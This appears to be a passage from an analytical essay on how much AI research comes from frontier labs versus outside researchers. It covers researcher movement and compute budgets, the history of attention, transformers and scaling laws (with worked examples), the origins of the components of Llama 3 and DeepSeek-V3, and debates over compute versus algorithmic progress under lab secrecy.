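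None of this shows the labs' share of capabilities research. A full count would also include outsiders, such as university groups working on network design or training methods, NVIDIA's engineers and the staff of smaller model developers. Nearly everyone in machine learning who doesn't work on safety could count. So a secrecy regime confined to the labs would exclude most safety researchers, but it might exclude most capabilities researchers too.

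### From universities into industry

Many people now in company labs trained at universities, and the movement from universities to industry began long before ChatGPT. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70 percent of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in industry, compared with 20 percent two decades earlier. The number of research faculty had stayed roughly flat since 2006, while industry hiring had risen eightfold. Eastwood reports these figures in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, along with Ahmed's worry that this movement leaves fewer academics to train the next generation.

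Money and computing power explain much of the movement of researchers to industry. In 2021, American government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Industry models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. A new PhD who wanted to work on the largest models had little choice but to join a company.

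The 70 percent covers every kind of company, not just frontier labs, and the figures predate most of the hiring that followed ChatGPT. Since then, the move to industry has spread to more senior people and other disciplines. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts at prestigious institutions, including their own, Stanford and Texas. They argue that society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

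Some people leave AI companies for outside organisations. The AI Security Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies for salaries capped at £145,000 for those below the senior leadership. Others start outside the labs and end up on either side. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that many of the people their Google DeepMind team has advised on outside research projects now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute. But pay and computing power still mostly draw people to the companies.

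A lab that stopped publishing could still hire university graduates, and so would keep benefiting from the outside research they had done.

### Why headcount is a weak guide to influence

Safety researchers with the same skills can do very different work depending on the resources they have. Farquhar and Shah write that their team has frontier models, information about how Google produced them, and substantial compute, which allows research that would be hard to do outside a frontier lab. They also have many project ideas that gain little from being inside a lab, and say it can be better to do these externally. Headcount is a more reliable guide to influence for these projects than for work on a lab's newest model.

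Even the best-connected outsiders have limited access. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and describes its access to the companies' development approaches as privileged, yet The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how developers train the top models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. If companies stopped cooperating, a hundred people at the institute could quickly lose much of their influence.

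The frontier labs have far more compute than outside researchers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, or more than $100 million a day. The AI Security Institute's annual budget is about $88 million. Much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, but even if only a tenth went on research, nine days of it would exceed the institute's annual budget. The institute can use more compute than its budget would buy, because it has priority access to publicly funded British computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The labs don't disclose how much of their compute goes to safety teams. In an earlier hiring post, Google DeepMind's safety team said its biggest bottleneck by far was people, not compute.

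AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments with limited supervision, have made headcount even less informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, it had used less agent work than human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

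An agent-day is not equivalent to a day of human work, because more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI warns that its measures of code and experiments are hard to interpret, because the steps that agents do badly will become bottlenecks. It also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

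AI models now do some alignment research too. Anthropic had its Claude models look for ways that weak models could supervise the training of stronger ones. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes later work in which Claude independently trained models to do better on public tests for problems such as deception and sycophancy.

If the 90 lab safety researchers on McAleese's list used agents at OpenAI's August rate, each agent-day were worth a human day, and outsiders had no agents, the labs' share of safety work would rise from 15 to 42 percent. All three assumptions overstate the labs' advantage, so the true effect must be smaller, but it grows as the agents improve.

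Outside researchers can also buy agents. Giving all 514 of them the same agent use as OpenAI's median researcher, at $600 a day for 250 working days a year, would cost about $77 million a year, equal to most of the AI Security Institute's budget. They would still have only the released models, while Chandar and Frazier note that lab staff use models months ahead of the public frontier.

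## The transformer and scaling laws

Almost every current large language model relies on two capabilities advances, the transformer design and scaling laws. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve when its developer adds compute, parameters or training text. The frontier labs in this case, Google, OpenAI and DeepMind, brought both advances into their present form, and all three built on earlier work from universities and other companies.

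### Attention in machine translation

In 2014 most neural translation systems were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sentence one word at a time. After each word the network updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, which has to carry everything the network needs from the words so far. One RNN, the encoder, turned an English sentence into a single list of fixed length, and another, the decoder, produced the French translation from that list. The list was the same length for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one, so quality dropped sharply on long sentences.

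Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) proposed the remedy in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Bahdanau was at Jacobs University Bremen and the other two were at the Université de Montréal. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each English word. Before the decoder produces each French word, a small network scores how relevant each English word is. In this method, called attention, the system converts the scores into weights that add up to one and gives the decoder the weighted average of the lists. Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to label which English word matches which French one.

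Attention helps translate "the man" into French as "l'homme", for example. The choice between le, la, les and l' depends on the noun that follows, and the system put weight on both English words before choosing l'.

Bahdanau and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human ones. Among systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. A conventional system that translated phrase by phrase still did better, at 33.3. The attention system beat it, narrowly, only on sentences whose words were all in the networks' vocabulary. The longest training run took 252 hours on one GPU, and most of the funding and computing came from Canadian public bodies.

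Bahdanau and colleagues credited a similar idea to Alex Graves, who had used it in 2013 to generate handwriting. In Graves's version, the weights could only move forwards along the text, a serious limitation when translating between languages with different word orders.

### What Google removed and added

Bahdanau's system still used RNNs to read its input and write its output. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the RNNs. All eight authors did the work at Google, though one, Aidan Gomez, was affiliated with the University of Toronto.

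An RNN cannot compute its hidden state for the tenth word until it has the one for the ninth. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this makes training hard to run in parallel, and that training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. With attention alone, a chip can process every word at once. But the system has to compare every pair of words, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the length.

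The transformer applies attention among the words of a single text, which researchers call self-attention. Others had used self-attention before, but nearly always together with an RNN. For each word, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The system multiplies the word's list of numbers by three learned tables to produce three new lists, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the word's query by the key of every word in the text and adds up the results, which gives one score for each word.
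3. It divides the scores by the square root of the length of a key. In the original model this was 8, because each key had 64 numbers. Without this step, large scores make training difficult.
4. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
5. It adds up the values of all the words in proportion to those weights. The total is the word's new list.

Suppose a text has three words, and the scores for one of them are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, which become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two-thirds of that word's new list comes from the first word.

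The 2017 model ran eight of these calculations side by side with different tables, so that different copies, or heads, could pick up different relationships. It then passed each word through a small ordinary network. Since the calculation does not depend on word order, Vaswani and colleagues added a signal marking each word's position. When the model generates text, a mask blocks it from using later words. The design also used existing techniques, including byte-pair encoding and layer normalization.

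The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, two points above the best earlier system, with less than a third of the compute. It trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, or 28 GPU-days, compared with about ten for Bahdanau's longest run. A well-funded university group could have paid for that, but the whole project cost more because the team also tried "countless model variants", according to the paper.

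A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace RNNs with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer with proposing scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention.

### From learning curves to scaling laws

Most of the evidence that much larger transformers would be worth building came from separate research on how performance changes with size, not from the transformer's better translation results.

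Researchers had long known that more data improves a model. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how much it helps. All nine authors worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company. They trained translation, language, image recognition and speech recognition models on larger and larger portions of the available data, using about 50 years of GPU time.

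In all four areas the error followed a power law, error = a × D^(−b), where D is the amount of data and a and b are constants. Every doubling of the data therefore cut the error by the same percentage. For word-level language models b was about 0.066, so each doubling cut the loss by a little over 4 percent. Older theory had predicted that b would be at least 0.5, in which case each doubling would have cut the loss by 29 percent or more.

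Baidu is hard to classify. It had far more computing power than most universities, and its Deep Speech 2 was among the best speech recognition systems of the time. But the company was not a leader in language modelling, so it makes more sense to treat it as outside the frontier labs.

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues then proposed a single formula relating error to both data and model size. The team came from MIT, Harvard, York University, Tel Aviv University and the start-up Neural Magic. In simplified form, the formula adds an error term that shrinks with more data, another that shrinks with more parameters, and a constant that neither reduces. They could predict the error of a full-sized model to within about 5 percent from models with a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on an eighth of the data. But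 their largest language model had only about 41 million parameters.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, changed how labs trained models. The team trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens, or text fragments, and found that the loss followed power laws in parameters, data and compute. For example, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, provided there was enough text.

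Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, held posts at both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who guided OpenAI's scaling laws project, was previously first author of Baidu's Deep Speech 2 paper, which also found that errors fell along a power law as data grew. OpenAI therefore probably gained some of its knowledge of scaling by hiring people who already had it.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and the training text only 1.8 times as long. Developers made similar choices. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

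Two years later, DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used roughly the same compute as Gopher and clearly outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3.

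Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it as training goes on. OpenAI had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made training on little text look less effective than it was. Many of OpenAI's models were also very small.

### Splitting a compute budget

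A developer usually knows how many operations it can afford and has to decide how to divide them. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss with this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. The formula has the same form as the simplified one that Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2019.

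If the budget is 6 × 10^22 operations, N × D must equal 10^22. The table gives four combinations of N and D that meet this budget, including the one that Kaplan and colleagues' advice implies.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Model-size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 billion (Kaplan's advice) | 65 billion | 0.064 | 0.385 | 2.139 |
| 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.074 | 0.342 | 2.106 |
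| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.162 | 0.179 | 2.031 |
| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 0.354 | 0.094 | 2.138 |

The model with 10 billion parameters has the lowest loss because its two penalties are about equal. The largest and smallest models waste compute in opposite ways and end up with almost the same loss. Even small reductions in loss take a great deal of compute. With the best split, a developer could match the first row's loss with about a sixth of the compute.

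The rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter, or about 22 billion parameters and 450 billion tokens here. The predicted loss is only slightly higher, at 2.038, because the curve is flat near its lowest point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimizes only the loss for a given training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may prefer a smaller one trained on much more text, since it will be cheaper to run.

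The formula's exact constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an outside replication attempt, found that DeepMind had reported implausibly narrow confidence intervals. The replicators could only partially reconstruct the lab's data.

Scaling laws also let a lab use small training runs to plan a much larger one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute.

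### How much the two advances were worth

One way to compare these advances with other improvements is by how much compute each one saves. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations account for this progress. Most of the team is at MIT, and one member, Jonathan Rosenfeld, was first author of the 2019 scaling paper. They first ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, position signals, normalization, learning-rate schedules and the method for updating weights. Most of these changes reduced the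 compute needed by less than a factor of two.

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains, including the gain from replacing LSTMs (a widely used type of RNN) with transformers, gave 21.7-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data and better ways to split text into tokens, added less than another factor of ten, so they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

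They explain the rest by arguing that some innovations help more as compute grows. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each. With ten times the compute, the transformer's loss above the floor fell by about 19 percent and the LSTM's by about 14 percent. This difference compounds, so the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these fits to the 2023 compute frontier, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers.

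They separately calculated a 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla's rebalancing, assuming that DeepMind's formula is correct and that developers had previously followed Kaplan's advice. All the other changes together contributed 2.6-fold, which brings the total, including the transformer's gain, to about 3,360-fold. Because these effects multiply, they compared the gains on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the rebalancing make up 88 percent of the total.

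The total is very uncertain. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 gives 6,930-fold, about twice as much. In one sensitivity test, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction produced totals ranging from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho objects that the study infers gains at the frontier from experiments about five orders of magnitude smaller. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs, and the transformer's advantage might grow faster or slower at sizes they could not test. Ho also thinks they gave too little attention to training data, which may explain a large part of recent progress. Ho still accepts that scale probably matters and concludes that almost all existing estimates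 of progress were misleading.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests an error in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Other studies put the gain at 7-fold or 20-fold and found that it rises with compute. If so, an even larger share of progress depends on scale, and some of the progress now attributed to the transformer and Chinchilla came from other innovations.

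Google's paper may also account for only part of the gain. The LSTM in the experiments had no attention, so the 352-fold figure combines the effects of Bahdanau and colleagues' idea and Google's decision to remove recurrence. An LSTM with attention might have closed some of the gap. The 3.7-fold gain came from correcting OpenAI's mistake, so a developer who had never followed OpenAI's advice would have gained much less.

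### Credit for the idea or for the demonstration

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced the LSTM with Sepp Hochreiter in 1997, is the most prominent advocate of crediting whoever published a method first. He has argued this for years, and traces the transformer back to a network he described in 1991. The argument for this view is that later work depends on earlier work. Google's team, for example, made the transformer by removing the RNN from earlier models and keeping attention.

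It is hard to decide how far back to trace an idea. One could trace attention to work in Montreal and Bremen in 2014, to Graves in 2013 or to Schmidhuber in 1991. Hestness and colleagues themselves cite a 2001 study whose results seem to follow a power law. It is also unclear whether later work always needed the earlier paper. Forethought argues that somebody would soon have found the transformer anyway, since even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

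Ho argues that ideas need to be demonstrated at scale because small-scale tests often give the wrong answer. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Someone has to pay for the larger tests that show which innovations still work. Gundlach and colleagues also argue that limits on compute would make important innovations harder to discover, as well as less useful. On this view, publishing an idea without testing it at scale leaves most of the work undone.

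Hestness and colleagues found that changing the network design shifted the power law up or down but left its exponent the same, and concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and scale up the winners. Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict the claim about exponents, at least for LSTMs and transformers. But the transformer already outperformed the LSTM in their smallest tests, so small experiments would still have picked the right design, though they would have greatly understated its advantage at larger scales.

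Small experiments were a much less reliable guide to dividing compute between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's and DeepMind's recommendations perform about equally well at the sizes OpenAI tested, and that their performance differs only at larger scales. The argument for crediting demonstration is therefore stronger for scaling laws than for the transformer.

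The table applies both rules to the two histories. It treats a result as a demonstration if the model was large for its time.

| Advance | First publication | Demonstration at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Bremen and Montreal, 2014 | Google, 2017 |
| The transformer | Google, 2017 | Google and OpenAI, by 2020 |
| Power law in data | Baidu, 2017 | OpenAI, 2020 |
| Joint formula for data and model size | MIT and others, 2019 | OpenAI, 2020 |
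| Equal growth of model and text | DeepMind, 2022 | DeepMind, 2022 |

Outsiders have three of the five advances if credit goes to the first publication, but frontier labs have all five if it goes to the demonstration. Counting Baidu as a frontier lab would reduce the outsiders' three to two.

AI researchers tend to divide credit for scaling laws between Baidu and OpenAI. Hoffmann and colleagues credit Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI with first showing a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude, which is credit for the scale of the result. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the Baidu work as an early suggestion and OpenAI's as the first systematic observation in language modelling. Both descriptions are fair, but a reader who saw only the credit given to OpenAI would miss Baidu's outside contribution.

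The effect of secrecy depends on what each advance required. Bahdanau and colleagues needed one GPU and the published literature, and Rosenfeld and colleagues needed models that a university could train. Chinchilla took about 25,000 times as many operations as Google's 2017 transformer, so almost no one outside the largest companies could have run that test. DeepMind had the compute, but it could diagnose OpenAI's mistake only because OpenAI had published its results, formulas and learning-rate schedule. For GPT-4, OpenAI published the general form of its scaling law but kept the model's size and training compute secret, so an outsider who suspected a similar mistake in 2023 could not have checked.

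## The components of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

A large language model depends on dozens of smaller inventions besides the transformer and scaling laws. Peter Barnett, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Outside researchers made about half of them, including most of the techniques for using chips more efficiently. Frontier labs made most of the changes to the network and to how it learns.

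Barnett chose these models because they were the best open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail. The catalogue includes methods inherited from earlier versions, such as Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. A method qualified only if the developers used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used.

Four entries show the range:

- **Rotary position embedding (RoPE)**, from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, gives a transformer information about word order. It rotates each word's query and key by an angle proportional to the word's position, so the score between the fifth and seventh words depends on the gap of two places.
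- **ZeRO**, from Microsoft, saves memory when many chips train one model. Each chip would normally hold a full copy of the weights and the running records that training needs. With ZeRO, each chip holds a slice and fetches the rest when it needs it.
- **AdamW**, from the University of Freiburg, corrects a flaw in the Adam method for updating weights. Adam's adjustment of each weight's step size had also weakened weight decay for some weights, and AdamW applies the decay separately.
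- **Multi-head latent attention**, from DeepSeek, compresses the keys and values that a model stores for earlier words, which cuts the memory it needs to generate text.

### Who made the 36 components

Barnett's table gives each entry's sector and country but not the company. The table below assigns the 29 industry entries to companies by their authors' employers and keeps Barnett's seven academic entries as they are.

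| Type of innovation | Frontier labs | Other companies | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Data and tokenization | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cheaper or faster computation | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Training across many chips | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Training process | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **19** | **10** | **7** |

Among the frontier labs, Google has seven entries (including DeepMind's Chinchilla), Meta six, DeepSeek five and OpenAI one. NVIDIA and Microsoft have three each. Zhuiyi, the British chip designer Graphcore, the software company ServiceNow and the Singaporean internet company Sea have one each.

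The academic entries are AdamW, byte-pair encoding, FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention), RMSNorm (a form of layer normalization that needs less computation), annealing (finishing pretraining on high-quality data), warp specialization (dividing work among a GPU's threads) and context parallelism (splitting a long text across chips).

Outsiders therefore made 17 of the 36 entries, or 47 percent. They made 12 of the 16 in the two rows about computing efficiency and training across many chips, but only five of the other 20. One reason may be that it is easier to show that a faster way of doing the same calculation works. The result is mathematically identical, so nobody has to train a large model to check that quality hasn't suffered. Outsiders made ten of the 13 entries of this type. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which sell chips and computing services, also have a commercial reason to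 make training run well on their hardware.

Barnett lists five components under both models: the transformer, RoPE, byte-pair encoding, ZeRO and AdamW. Of these, only the transformer came from a frontier lab. DeepSeek-V3 also uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU (a Google invention), but Barnett lists them only under Llama 3, so the real overlap is larger. Papers don't always cite widely used methods, so a catalogue based on citations will probably miss some of the older ones.

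Including the developers' own work lowers the outside researchers' share. Nine entries are Meta's contributions to Llama 3 or DeepSeek's to DeepSeek-V3. Of the 27 methods that the two companies took from elsewhere, outside researchers made 17, or 63 percent.

The in-house entries also make the outside share appear to be falling. Outsiders made 13 of the 22 entries from before 2023 but four of the 14 from 2023 and 2024. Eight of the other ten recent entries are in-house work. Without in-house entries, the outside share is 13 of 21 in the earlier period and four of six in the later one, but these are too few entries to show a trend.

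### How far the tally can move

Microsoft is the hardest company to place. Treating it as a frontier lab would cut the outsiders' total to 14, or 39 percent.

Crediting each paper to its first author's university would raise it. Six industry entries have first authors with university posts:

| Entry | Company | First author's university |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | Meta | University of Washington |
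| Multi-token prediction | Meta | École des Ponts |
| DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts design | DeepSeek | Peking University |
| Load balancing without an auxiliary loss | DeepSeek | Peking University |
| ZeRO-Offload | Microsoft | UC Merced |
| PTD-P, which combines three ways of splitting a model | NVIDIA | Stanford |

Under this rule there would be 13 academic entries, and outsiders would have 21 of the 36, or 58 percent. That seems too generous to outsiders for the four entries from frontier labs, because their authors also had positions at the company and used its resources. Secrecy rules that ended such arrangements could still have prevented the work, which matters more for policy than who gets the credit.

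The range of 39 to 58 percent counts every entry equally, though some are clearly more important than others. The transformer is one entry, and so is DeepSeek's confirmation of OpenAI's fill-in-the-middle training. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain in pretraining efficiency to the transformer and Chinchilla, both from Google. The tally is better evidence of how many organisations a frontier model depends on than of how much each one contributed.

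### What the work cost

Barnett studied whether governments could slow AI progress by capping researchers' compute. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible under a strict cap of either the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which fit in a single server. A modestly funded outside group could therefore have run the published experiments behind about half of the innovations.

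The two halves contain different innovations. Nineteen entries took less compute than GPT-2, and two more took about as much. ZeRO is one of the nineteen because its experiments used almost no total operations, but they ran on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. PTD-P needed the equivalent of almost 500. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 entries, and 14 of those used the equivalent of eight H100s or fewer.

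An outsider with one server would have to stay within both limits. Only 12 entries, a third of the catalogue, clearly stay within both, and outsiders made eight of them.

A group could exceed the GPT-2 cap by running its server for longer. A server with eight H100s has a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10^22 operations a month. Multi-head latent attention took DeepSeek 1.56 × 10^23 operations, which would be more than seven months of work on that server at its peak. Meta's multi-token prediction would have taken a year and a half. Real training runs well below the peak, so both would take longer.

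University researchers can sometimes use much more than one server. The annealing result comes from DataComp-LM, a project whose contributors included university researchers and staff from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. Its experiments used 1.25 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than Barnett's figure for Chinchilla.

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used also grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of a typical innovation nearly doubles annually. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s, which few university groups could afford.

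All these figures cover only the experiments in the published papers, so they leave out failed attempts, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. The failed attempts could matter a lot, because many good ideas look useless in small tests. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gives a made-up example of a mixture-of-experts design that saves 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. An outsider who tested it on one server might well have dropped it. Barnett's half is therefore an upper estimate of what outsiders could have discovered, at least for innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

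### An earlier count that favoured Google

In 2023, Cottier and colleagues tried to measure adoption by checking which of the ten largest documented language models used each of 26 innovations. The models included Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Meta's first LLaMA. Google's 14 innovations were adopted 55 times, OpenAI's five were adopted 19 times, and Meta's three were adopted 13 times.

Applying their method to Barnett's catalogue gives a much more even result. Across the two models, outside innovations account for 21 adoptions and frontier-lab innovations for 20. The main reason is that Cottier and colleagues left out purely academic work, including Adam.

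Their list also divides Google's work more finely. The 2017 transformer paper accounts for three entries, covering the general architecture, its signal for word position and its encoder-decoder layout. A 2018 Google paper accounts for two more. The list has no methods for spreading training across many chips, while outsiders developed seven of the nine such methods in Barnett's catalogue. Only four innovations appear on both lists: the transformer, Chinchilla's scaling laws, RoPE and SwiGLU.

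Cottier and colleagues call their choices of innovations, origins and models somewhat arbitrary. They are right to be cautious, since removing one entry, OpenAI's prompting method, would have put Meta ahead of OpenAI.

### What closed models hide

Both studies depend on developers' descriptions of their models. The most capable models in 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which don't publish such descriptions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, in remarks reported by IT之家, that labs usually keep even the amount of training compute secret for competitive reasons.

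Outsiders with special access can see more, but they can't always share what they learn. The nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

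Closed models probably now contain important methods missing from Barnett's catalogue, whose newest entry dates from December 2024. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. These figures don't show which methods produced the improvement or who invented them.

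The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, offer some evidence of what closed labs use. According to OpenAI's model card, they use RMSNorm, RoPE, SwiGLU and grouped-query attention, all of which are in Barnett's catalogue. RMSNorm and RoPE came from outside researchers, and SwiGLU and grouped-query attention came from Google. This suggests that closed labs draw on the same public methods, although a company has good reason to leave its best secrets out of a model it gives away.

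A closed lab would need many secret methods to make outsiders marginal in a simple count. If it used all 27 of the methods that Meta and DeepSeek took from elsewhere, it would need 41 secret inventions of its own before the outsiders' 17 fell to a quarter of the total. That is plausible for a company with thousands of staff and billions of dollars of compute, but nobody outside the company can check. A few secret methods with very large effects would matter more than the number of methods.

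### Compute or algorithms

Secrecy about methods matters more if the methods contribute more to progress. If nearly all progress came from using more compute for training, a lab could publish every technique and still keep its lead.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come close to that view for the most capable models. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted an equation in which a model's score depends on its training compute, its release period, the company that made it and whatever is left over. The release period captures methods that spread across the whole field, while the company term captures the "secret sauce", such as private data or better engineering.

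Compute explains only 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models. But it accounts for 77 percent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best in the last period. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress made compute only 7.5 times as effective. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in compute makes up 81 percent of these two gains combined.

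Kaplan gave what sounds like the opposite answer for Anthropic in December 2026. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart), *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he argues that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He also argues that a training run's total compute has become a much worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. He even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26 operations.

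The two claims are about different things. Mertens and colleagues compare models from many companies, whose training compute differed by factors of thousands. With differences that large, compute is bound to explain a lot. Kaplan describes how one company's models improved over time. If their compute stayed within a fairly narrow range, most of the improvement must have come from something else. The periods also differ, since Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, before the recent acceleration in pretraining.

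They also define compute differently. Mertens and colleagues calculate it from a model's size and the length of its training text, so they attribute any gain from reinforcement learning to the company or the leftover term. Kaplan counts such gains as algorithmic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. None of that improvement would appear in Barnett's catalogue of pretraining methods.

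Kaplan has the advantage of knowing how much compute Anthropic used. Mertens and colleagues have to rely on estimates for closed models, and Anthropic says that outsiders usually overestimate its compute. An overestimate could also affect the GPT-4.5 result. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens, or about 8 × 10^23 operations, so a 5,000-fold increase implies roughly 4 × 10^27 for GPT-4.5. If that is ten times too high, better methods account for the missing factor of ten, and compute's share falls from 81 to 59 percent.

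Anthropic's claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest could still have used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its experience may not apply to other labs.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress fall between the two. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found works out to three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded, puts the rate at about sixfold a year. At these rates, a lab cut off from new methods for two years would need roughly ten to 36 times as much compute to keep up.

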